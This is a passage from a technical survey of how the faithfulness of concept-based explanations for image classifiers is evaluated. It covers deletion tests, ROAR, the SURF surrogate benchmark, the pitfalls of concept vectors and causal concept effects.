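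Methods can have similar insertion scores but very different deletion scores. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet, ICE, CRAFT and FACE had insertion scores of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.97, but deletion scores of 0.48, 0.75 and 0.89. FACE's lead over CRAFT in deletion was 0.14 on ImageNet but 0.03 on the face dataset, which has four classes. The paper suggests that with so few classes, a few concepts are enough to restore accuracy, while removing them may not fully disrupt the predictions.

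Results from different papers are hard to compare because each paper deletes concepts in its own way. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) lists the variants. One of the methods, CDISCO, finds directions with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and scores them with gradients.

| Method | What the test changes | How it removes a concept | What it measures |
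|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey fill | Accuracy |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Masking | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey fill | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Network weights | Setting the concept's weights to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Concept values | Setting the value to zero | The class's logit |

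The ideal shape of the curve is also open to debate. Vielhaben and colleagues want accuracy to fall sharply, but over more than one concept. With the PCA version of ICE and the version of MCD that requires orthogonal subspaces, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, and they concluded that these methods find only one relevant concept per class. An area score can't detect this problem, because a single concept that covered the whole object would get an excellent score even though an analyst would learn little from it beyond the class name.

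### Whether the concept is really gone

Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not delete it, and may affect other concepts as well. This can happen when concept directions overlap. Suppose the stripes direction is $(1,0)$, the grass direction is $(0.6,0.8)$, and an image has 1 unit of stripes and 2 of grass, so its activations are $(2.2,1.6)$. Setting the stripes value to zero leaves $(1.2,1.6)$, which still extends 1.2 units along the stripes direction, so a later layer that responds to this direction would still detect stripes.

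Deleting pixels has a similar problem, because the shape of the hole carries information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that when the deleted pixels are filled with a fixed colour, the masks alone reveal almost as much about an image's class as the masked images do. A deletion test can therefore give a poor score to a ranking that correctly puts a bird's pixels first, because the bird-shaped hole still shows that there was a bird. The paper's remedy, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy estimates of the missing pixels so that its outline is harder to see.

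### Inputs unlike the training data

The other objection is that deletion produces inputs or activations that the model never saw in training, so its behaviour on them may have little to do with the deleted concept. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so the original network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

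Deleting features without retraining the model can make a bad ranking look good. Hooker and colleagues built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they reached the informative ones. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), trains a new model after each round of deletion. When they ran it on photographs, integrated gradients and the other basic heatmap methods did no better than a random ranking.

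A weakness of ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes, and the new model may learn to use features that the original ignored. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) also reject part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that, for a given trained model, any drop is clearly caused by replacing the features.

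Hase and colleagues object that a model's response to inputs unlike its training data depends on accidents of training. In their example, a classifier learns to judge single words as positive or negative. To score a word, the analyst replaces it with a marker for a hidden word and measures the change in the output. The classifier never saw the marker in training, so its output for the marker depends mainly on the random starting weights and similar choices, and every score includes this arbitrary number. They suggest training the model from the start on inputs with random parts removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six text datasets, but it isn't an option for someone auditing a finished model.

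Retraining doesn't make the test reliable either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as one rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the model. They then blurred the heatmaps of several attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

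The same bias probably affects concept tests that delete image regions. Segments are compact blocks, so a method with large, solid segments may do well for the same reason as the rectangle. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) includes a useful control, deleting the same number of randomly chosen items and comparing the results.

Unfamiliar inputs can also distort the scores when a method computes them by removal. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) created data with 20 features, all noisy readings of the same hidden value. In the outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five features the highest scores. Ordinary Shapley values, which mix features from different data points, failed to do so for a quarter of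 the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more.

Frye and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit the problem. They adjusted a model that predicts income so that the Shapley value for sex fell to zero, without changing its predictions for 98.5% of the data. Their solution is to fill in missing features with values that are realistic given the remaining ones, which gave similar scores for sex in the original and adjusted models. This is the averaging option from the first section, and its drawback is that a feature can get credit merely because it is correlated with one that the model uses.

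### Deletion at the last layer and before it

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and exclude them from their benchmark. They argue that the problems with deleting pixels also apply to deleting activations, because a highly nonlinear model behaves unpredictably outside its usual range.

That argument is weaker at the last layer, where most concept methods work. The head there is a weighted sum, so removing a concept changes the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, however unusual the resulting activations are. But the test is too easy at this layer. Fel and colleagues proved that occlusion, integrated gradients and two other rules always give the best possible ranking there. A good result therefore confirms that the contributions were calculated correctly, but it would be just as good if the dictionary had missed most of what the network uses.

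The test can be informative at earlier layers because it can fail there. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to image classifiers with a built-in sparse autoencoder, so that the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction. These layers have no constant terms, and for a given image they act as a weighted sum whose weights depend on that image. The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the logit at any layer. The design lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 points. Deleting concepts in order of contribution reduced the logit and the accuracy much faster than deleting them in order of gradient or Sobol index, especially at earlier layers.

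In one of the earlier blocks, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that contribute to every decision, and they regard the collapse as a sign of faithful scores. But if these concepts are present in every image, the later layers have never received input without them, and some of the collapse may be a reaction to unfamiliar activations. When the researchers repeated the test without deleting these concepts, their ranking still did clearly better than the others. The problem affects comparisons between rankings less than it affects the size of any single drop, because every ranking is tested with the same kind of deletion.

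### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A surrogate test leaves the input unchanged. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an input $x$, and $e(x)$ the explanation. A surrogate $s$ turns the explanation into a predicted output, and a distance $d$ measures how far the prediction is from the real one:

$$\text{faithfulness error} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[d\big(f(x),\, s(e(x))\big)\Big].$$

Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness over all possible inputs, but in practice they average over test images. An explanation is completely faithful if the surrogate reproduces the model's output for every input.

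A surrogate that adds the contributions of stripes and grass to the head's constant predicts the correct logit of 5 for the zebra photograph factorised by hand earlier.

The result depends on the choice of surrogate and distance, so Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements:

- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the calculation a person would have to do to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that calculation needs another neural network, the person still doesn't know how the model reached its output.
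- The surrogate should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. Otherwise the scores could be wrong without affecting the result.
- The distance should cover all of the model's outputs, not just the predicted class.

FACE shows why the last requirement matters. For the dog breed "English springer", the reconstructions from ICE and CRAFT still ranked the correct class first but considerably changed the probabilities of the other classes.

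Two earlier surrogate tests meet none of these requirements, according to Kumar and Ahuja. ICE's test decodes the concept values and runs the original head on the result, so it measures a form of fidelity error. ConceptSHAP's completeness score uses a small trained network for the decoding. Both tests check only the predicted or the correct class, and neither uses the importance scores, so they can't show whether those scores are right. They can still help an analyst who wants to know how good the dictionary is by itself.

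### SURF: a weighted sum and two errors

Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), predicts the logit of class $i$ as

$$\hat y_i = b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\,u_{i,k},$$

where $u_{i,k}$ is the image's value for the $k$-th concept of that class, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance and $b_i$ is the head's own constant. With five concepts, a person would need five multiplications and a sum. Nothing in the formula has to be trained.

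The formula has the same form as the last layer of a classifier. Apart from the constant, a class's logit is the projection of the activations onto the direction of the class's weight vector, multiplied by that vector's length. A single concept with that direction, and with that length as its importance, reproduces the logit exactly.

SURF measures two errors for each image and averages them over the test set. If there are $C$ classes, with logits $y_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the errors are

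$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |\hat y_i - y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |\hat p_i - p_i| .$$

The probability error is the share of probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes, from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has logits of 6, 0 and 0 for three classes, and the surrogate predicts logits of 1, 0 and 0. The first class scores highest in both, but its probability is 0.995 under the network and only 0.576 under the surrogate. The probability error is 0.42 and the logit error is 1.67.

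Kumar and Ahuja use both the logit error and the probability error because each has a weakness. Logits have no common scale, so a logit error of 2 may be large for one network and small for another, and averaging over all classes gives little weight to the predicted one. The probability error is easier to interpret, but it barely reflects even large logit errors for classes with probabilities near zero.

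### Checking the tests with random explanations

A faithfulness test should give worse results as an explanation becomes more random. Kumar and Ahuja checked this with a ResNet-50 they had fine-tuned to recognise the 101 object classes in Caltech-101. They started with a "perfect" explanation, which used each class's own weights as that class's only concept. They then replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1, and then replaced the directions as well. The table shows the probability error, averaged over ten runs.

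| Explanation | SURF | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's test gave the same perfect result when the importances were random, because the test never uses them. ConceptSHAP's test gave a far better result for the completely random explanation than for the perfect one, with its surrogate choosing the same class as the network for 98% of images in the random case and 9% in the perfect case. The trained part of the surrogate can evidently learn to produce the network's class from meaningless inputs. Yeh and colleagues similarly warned that random directions carry some information.

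The poor ConceptSHAP result suggests that the surrogate's training failed, because a network of this kind could in principle have reproduced the logits exactly from the perfect explanation, as long as no class's weights are a combination of the others'. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the surrogate to match the logits instead of the probabilities, it did badly in all three cases, and its logit error in the case where everything was random rose from 0.54 to 1.72. The test is hard to rely on because its result depends so much on how the surrogate is trained.

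SURF has an advantage in this check because the perfect explanation is the last layer itself, and the surrogate has the same form. But the check does show that SURF responds to wrong importances, which neither of the other tests can do. It also shows that agreement on the top class reveals little about whether the importances are right. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the network's class for 97.5% of the images, but its ranking of all 101 classes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the network's.

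### The benchmark of seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven ways of discovering concepts, with five concepts per output. The table gives the results for the same ResNet-50. The last row repeats the completely random explanation from the check, which had one concept per class.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation over all classes | Same top class as the network |
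|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.000 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, though they set no threshold for faithfulness. Even with the SAE, almost 20% of the probability ends up on the wrong classes. Four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation.

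ICE and MCD still predict the network's class about 99% of the time because this requires only that the right logit be the largest. Both fit a separate dictionary to each class, so an image of a chair probably has high values for the chair concepts and low values for those of other classes. The chair's sum is then the largest even if its size is wrong. The low rank correlations show that the surrogates barely reproduce the order of the remaining classes. An analyst could use such an explanation to predict the network's classification, but not its confidence or its second-ranked class.

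This success doesn't extend to every network. Kumar and Ahuja also tested a VGG11, where ICE's surrogate predicted the same class as the network for 94% of images, and an InceptionV3, where it did so for only 50%. The SAE had the lowest probability error on both, but its error on VGG11 was 0.567.

The second task was to predict which of several attributes, such as a hat, a face has. MCD's surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of attributes, the SAE's on 81.9% and ICE's on 76.1%. CDISCO and ConceptSHAP were close to 50%, and CRAFT was at 19.6%. CRAFT's concept values and Sobol indices are never negative, so its weighted sum can't lower an attribute's score. Its surrogate probably predicted that most attributes were present when the network predicted they were absent.

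The third task was to estimate a person's age with a vision transformer. Only two methods could handle it. The SAE surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's estimates differed from people's true ages by 5.14 years on average, so the SAE's error is substantial.

### Why the errors are so large

One of Kumar and Ahuja's two explanations is that most of the methods build each class's dictionary only from images of that class. To predict all 101 logits for a photograph of a chair, SURF must represent the chair with the concepts for pianos, lobsters and other classes, which were never meant to represent it. ICE and CRAFT are affected most because their non-negative concept values are not a linear function of the activations. MCD and HU-MCD do better because their subspaces cover more of the layer. The SAE avoids the problem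 because all classes share its dictionary of 505 concepts.

The other explanation is that most methods aren't designed to reproduce the logits. ConceptSHAP is designed to recover accuracy. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for the whole logit, but only by including a leftover part that people can't interpret. The benchmark therefore sets MCD's leftover to zero. MCD's sum would be exact with the leftover included, so the 0.426 measures how much of the prediction depends on it.

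Some errors may also come from how the researchers adapted the methods. CDISCO's published code lacked the gradient computation, so they wrote their own. For ConceptSHAP, they started from another group's version, learned 100 shared concepts and kept only the top five for each class, which discarded most of what the method had found. Each MCD concept is a subspace with an importance for each of its dimensions, so five MCD concepts are not comparable with five directions.

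### More concepts don't always help

Adding concepts should make an explanation more complete, but it also gives people more to read and remember. Earlier papers mostly chose the number of concepts by habit, for example 10 for ICE and 25 for ACE and CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja used SURF to see what additional concepts contribute.

Using more concepts with CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved the results only marginally or made at least one of the errors worse. The SAE's results improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, until they reached a plateau that could be a natural place to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD with few concepts but less faithful with many. Its developers had reported better faithfulness overall, using a deletion test.

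The two kinds of test therefore lead to different advice about how many concepts to use. In FACE's deletion and insertion tests, going from 5 to 25 concepts brought large gains for a dictionary much like CRAFT's. With SURF, CRAFT gained little or nothing from more concepts. A larger dictionary can rebuild the activations more accurately and still fail SURF if the importances don't convert its concept values into logits.

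### What SURF can't measure

SURF treats an importance as the amount one unit of a concept adds to the logit. Some scores measure something else, such as CRAFT's importances, which are Sobol indices, or shares of variance. NMF dictionaries also have no fixed scale. Doubling a direction's length and halving the concept's values leaves the rebuilt activations and the Sobol index unchanged but halves SURF's prediction for that concept. Part of CRAFT's error may therefore come from mismatched units. This would fit its results on object classification, where the surrogate usually found the right class but its probability error was close to that of a random explanation.

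ICE may have a similar problem. The supplement reports that its importances came from TCAV but doesn't specify whether this means the usual count of signs or the underlying derivative. At the last layer the derivative is the correct weight, while the count is a fraction between 0 and 1. Fitting one scaling factor per method before measuring the errors would help to show whether they come from the units or from the explanation itself.

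Kumar and Ahuja could reply that a person looking at CRAFT's output has the same difficulty, because the displayed strengths and Sobol indices aren't enough to calculate a logit. That is a fair criticism of the explanation as a whole, but it doesn't show that the concepts are wrong or that they would fail with a different score. The benchmark did not include NMF with integrated gradients, the combination that Fel and colleagues recommend.

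The requirement to cover all classes also puts dictionaries built for one class at a disadvantage. A zebra dictionary doesn't need to describe a lobster to explain why the zebra logit was high. Explaining why the network preferred "zebra" to "horse" does require both logits, and probabilities depend on all of them. Reporting the error for the predicted class separately would serve both purposes. Kumar and Ahuja did this when checking the tests but not in the benchmark, so the benchmark results don't show how well the class-specific methods explain the logits they were built for.

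Averages can hide such differences in other ways. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a surrogate built to imitate a model near a single input. The surrogate matched the model much better on average across all sampled inputs than near the input being explained, because most samples lay further away, where the match was closer. The same surrogate can therefore get a good or a bad score depending on which inputs the tester includes. SURF's test set, which contained equal numbers of images from each class, may differ from the images an auditor cares about.

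SURF also works only at the last layer, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge. If it were extended to earlier layers by adding up each image's attribution scores and comparing the total with the logit, a rule that assigned the entire logit to one arbitrary concept would have no error. SURF prevents this by using the same importances for every image. At earlier layers, however, the correct weights change from image to image, as they do in FaCT, so fixed importances would penalise even scores that account for the output exactly.

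The perfect explanation in the randomisation check is perfect only by SURF's measure. It has one concept per class, so it explains the network's choice of "chair" only by the activations pointing in the chair direction. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend combining SURF with a test of whether people understand the concepts. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues combine the two kinds of test by giving the explanation to an automated simulator and checking how well the simulator predicts the model's outputs. This method doesn't require turning the explanation into a weighted sum, and it takes into account how clearly the explanation presents its concepts. But the result also depends on the simulator's abilities, so a wrong prediction could be due to either the simulator or the explanation.

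## Errors that come from the concepts rather than the scores

A surrogate test such as SURF compares numbers without checking the labels attached to them. If someone swapped the labels "stripes" and "grass" in an explanation, its faithfulness error would stay the same, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion. A correct scoring rule can therefore still mislead if the concept is flawed.

An analyst can trust the statement "stripes contributed 6 to the zebra logit" only if the layer encodes stripes, the network uses the direction that represents them, and "stripes" is the right name for that direction. Scoring rules address only the second condition. The analyst has to check the other two separately, and both checks depend on the images and labels that define the concept.

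### One name, two directions

Concept methods look for concepts in a probe dataset, a collection of labelled images that usually differs from the network's training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

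One method predicted the network's output from a weighted sum of the concept labels. For the class "hockey arena", the largest weights went to grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20k, but to plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Some of this difference may come from vocabulary, since an explanation can't include an ice rink if the dataset has no label for one. Another method, NetDissect, labels each neuron with a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

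The researchers also trained CAVs for 32 concepts on each dataset. On average, the CAVs ranked an image with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two CAVs for "rock" can therefore get unrelated attribution scores from the same network.

This doesn't prove either name is wrong, because a classifier's weights also compensate for whatever else varies in its dataset. But a CAV's accuracy shows only that the layer encodes rocks, not which of many usable directions the network relies on. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who tested each method on only one network, recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but few datasets have concept labels.

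Someone can also alter the examples on purpose. Brown and Kvinge (2023), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, found that small changes to the concept images can make an important concept appear unimportant, or an irrelevant one important, without changing the network. Random noise in the examples also shifted the scores, so the problem doesn't require an attacker. They tested a version of TCAV and a visualisation method, but attribution scores that use CAVs probably share the weakness, because the changes affect the CAV itself. An auditor who receives concept images from a model's developer should collect a second set independently.

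### When colour and shape occur together

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for red and one for triangles, each 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise. The "triangle" logit is three times the second activation, so colour has no effect on it. An analyst collects examples of red, but all of them are red triangles. Each property appears in half of the random images. The average activations are $(1,1)$ for the examples and $(0.5,0.5)$ for the random images, so the difference of means gives a CAV of about $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between red and triangle.

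A green triangle has activations $(0,1)$. Its projection onto the "red" CAV is 0.71, and the logit's slope in that direction is $3 \times 0.71 = 2.12$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies the two, so "red" gets a score of 1.5, half the logit of 3, even though the image contains no red. The perpendicular direction gets the other 1.5, so the scores still add up exactly to the logit.

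The layer encodes red, but the network doesn't use it. The direction is misnamed because it represents a mixture of red and triangular. More varied examples would fix this. If half the red examples showed other shapes, their average would be $(1, 0.5)$, the CAV would be $(1,0)$, and red would correctly score zero for every image.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found the same kind of mixing in trained networks. They generated images of shapes in different colours and textures. The CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive association when every combination was equally likely. When red and triangle only occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

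In an intermediate version of the dataset, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. TCAV then gave red a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But if triangles were also the only red shapes in the test images, a network could treat every red shape as a triangle without making mistakes. Testing the network on a red striped square would show whether it does this.

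The choice of comparison images can also change what a direction means. On skin lesions, CAVs for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50% to 65% accurate at separating concept images from random ones. Nicolson and colleagues instead compared each concept with lesions that lacked the feature, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But a direction from "no streaks" to "irregular streaks" may represent streaks in general as much as their irregularity.

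*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) attributes the mixing to fitting each CAV separately on correlated data, and proposes separating the directions afterwards. Separating them presumably requires some images that show one concept without the other.

*ICON decomposition* analyses all the concepts together, dividing the variance of a layer's activations among them and the class label. It credits shared variance to the strongest contributor and reports the share that none of them explains. One test used a skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a microscope artefact. In the audit images, the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The artefact's score from an ordinary linear classifier rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, while its ICON score stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

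The early layers of this classifier still encoded the artefact, and the later ones filtered it out. Comparing layers can therefore help separate the concepts a model encodes from the ones it uses. But the rule for assigning shared variance is a convention, and it could credit the wrong concept when two concepts nearly always occur together.

### Changing the concept in the image

Recolouring the shapes would have avoided the confusion between red and triangle. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turn this idea into a score that doesn't need a concept direction:

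$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present while keeping everything else the same. Without it, the formula would compare images that contain the concept with images that don't, so the result would also include the effect of anything that tends to appear with the concept.

Goyal and colleagues trained networks to tell horizontal from vertical bars, much as Schrouff and colleagues did, but varied how often each colour occurred with each orientation. They measured the true effect of colour by recolouring the bars.

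| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | True effect | Estimate from generated images | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

A TCAV score is a share of images, so it doesn't measure the size of a concept's effect. Still, a score of 0.76 for a colour that the network ignores would mislead most readers.

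Photographs are harder to edit than bars. The estimates in the table come from a variational autoencoder that generates images from a random code, a class label and a concept label. Goyal and colleagues keep the code and the class fixed, switch the concept label, and average the change in the classifier's output. In a test with objects pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, this gave an estimate of 0.65, close to the true effect of 0.69. Starting from real images instead of random codes gave an estimate of only 0.35 for the same effect.

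CaCE requires that a concept can change by itself, which isn't possible for concepts that exclude each other. It also requires a generator that can separate the concept from others that usually appear with it, but the generator is trained on the same confounded data. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks: changing the class label should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless random label should have almost none. A generator can pass both and still confuse two concepts. CaCE also averages over images, so opposite effects can cancel, and it doesn't divide a single prediction among concepts.

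Bjøru and colleagues add a model of how the concepts influence one another. Their score is the probability of sufficiency, the probability that the classifier's output would have changed from $y$ to $y'$ if a concept had taken another value $c'$:

$$P\big(\hat y_{do(C=c')} = y' \mid x,\ \hat y = y\big).$$

In one test of the method, a classifier labelled faces as young or old. Among faces it labelled young that didn't have grey hair, making the hair grey changed the label with a probability of 0.318. The figure was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses had almost no effect, at 0.002.

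The results can differ sharply from TCAV's. For a classifier of attractiveness, TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 among women without them whom the classifier had labelled unattractive. For the young women in this group, the probability that arched eyebrows would change the label was only 0.034. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV score. But TCAV counts any small step towards the class, while the probability counts only changes that cross the decision boundary, so the two could differ even without confounding.

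The result depends on the causal model, which data alone can't determine. For young women without makeup, adding makeup changed the label from unattractive to attractive with a probability of 0.410 if the causal model included an effect of makeup on the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 if it did not. The framework also assumes that the listed concepts are independent of everything else in the image, and that the generator changes only what it should. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation violates the independence assumption and that the generated images with grey hair were of poorer quality. Some of the 0.318 may therefore come from flaws in the images.

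### Too few examples in a large layer

Concept examples are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples on average. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a flat boundary can almost always separate 50 images from another 50, whatever the images show, and countless other boundaries would separate them equally well.

A simple model shows how the error grows with the size of the layer. Suppose the concept images differ from the random images by a distance $\delta$ in one true direction, and each of the $d$ activations also varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n$ images in each set, the cosine similarity between the difference of means and the true direction is roughly

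$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}} .$$

For $\delta = 10\sigma$ and 50 images per set, the similarity is 0.91 in a layer with 512 activations, but only 0.16 in one with 100,000. Raising it to 0.85 in the larger layer would take about 5,000 images per set. With only 50, the direction found in that layer would still classify about 78% of new images correctly, so checking its accuracy might not reveal the problem. Real activations tend to vary together, so the actual error is smaller than this model suggests.

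Wenkmann and Garreau's result that a CAV's variance falls as $1/N$ treats the concept images as fixed. With enough random images, the CAV converges to one direction, but that direction still depends on which 50 photographs represent the concept.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

More examples may not help if the network never learned the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of a ResNet18. They measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers often explain with them. For a dataset of birds, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

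One explanation of the class "bathroom" gave the most weight to toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. The class scored 43.3%, while these concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilet down to 9.6% for screen door. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising concepts that are harder to recognise than the bathroom.

The comparison is uneven because the scene figures come from a network trained for that task, while each concept figure comes from only a linear classifier trained on fixed activations. A network might also respond to the white curve of a bathtub without representing whole bathtubs. The low concept figures are therefore stronger evidence that the name "bathtub" is wrong than that the network uses nothing related to bathtubs.

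*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) introduces U-ACE, a method that lowers the scores of concepts that the network seems to encode poorly. U-ACE defines each concept by a word and measures how strongly it appears in an image as $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between CLIP's vectors for the image and the word. It then checks how closely a direction in the network's activations can reproduce these strengths across the probe dataset, and expresses the mismatch as an angle $\alpha$. The concept's strength in the network should lie between $\cos(\theta+\alpha)$ and $\cos(\theta-\alpha)$. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees and the match is perfect, the strength is 0.5. If $\alpha$ is also 60 degrees, the strength could be anything from −0.5 to 1.

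A regression then predicts the logit from the concept strengths, with a penalty for relying on uncertain ones. In a simplified linear case, a concept's score is approximately

$$\frac{u \cdot w}{u \cdot u + \lambda\sigma^2},$$

where $u$ is the concept's average direction, $w$ the direction that determines the output, $\sigma$ the uncertainty in the concept's direction and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If $u$ and $w$ are the same vector of length 1, a concept known exactly scores 1, and one with $\lambda\sigma^2 = 3$ scores 0.25.

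The penalty matters most for long lists of concepts. Piratla and colleagues proved for this simplified case that an ordinary regression becomes less likely to rank the only relevant concept first as the analyst adds irrelevant ones. Each added noisy direction could match the output by chance. But a low U-ACE score can mean that a concept is irrelevant or that the estimate is uncertain, so the analyst should also report the uncertainty. In their tests, refitting the directions several times was a poor way to measure that uncertainty.

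### How many concepts people can handle

Long lists of concepts are also hard to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them ten photographs each. Some participants marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present, and the researchers calculated from their answers which of four classes the explanation would predict. Others saw no concepts and used example images to guess which class the network had predicted.

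| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions of the network's class | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

When participants could choose an explanation with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. This limit is based mainly on preference, since predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8. The participants also had little experience with machine learning, and developers might accept longer lists. A more basic problem is that even with the shortest list, people missed more than a quarter of the concepts, and a correctly named concept is of little use to someone who can't find it in the picture.

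### Minimal sets instead of scores

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of scores with small sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the prediction when the method erases every other concept from the activations. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if no smaller set within it has the same effect.

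Abductive and contrastive explanations distinguish "either is enough" from "both are needed", which a Shapley value can't do. Suppose a classifier predicts "zebra" when $\min(a+b,1)$ equals 1, and $a = b = 1$. Either concept alone preserves the prediction, so there are two abductive explanations, $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, and the only contrastive one is $\{a,b\}$. If the classifier uses $\min(a,b)$ instead, the only abductive explanation is $\{a,b\}$, and the contrastive ones are $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$.

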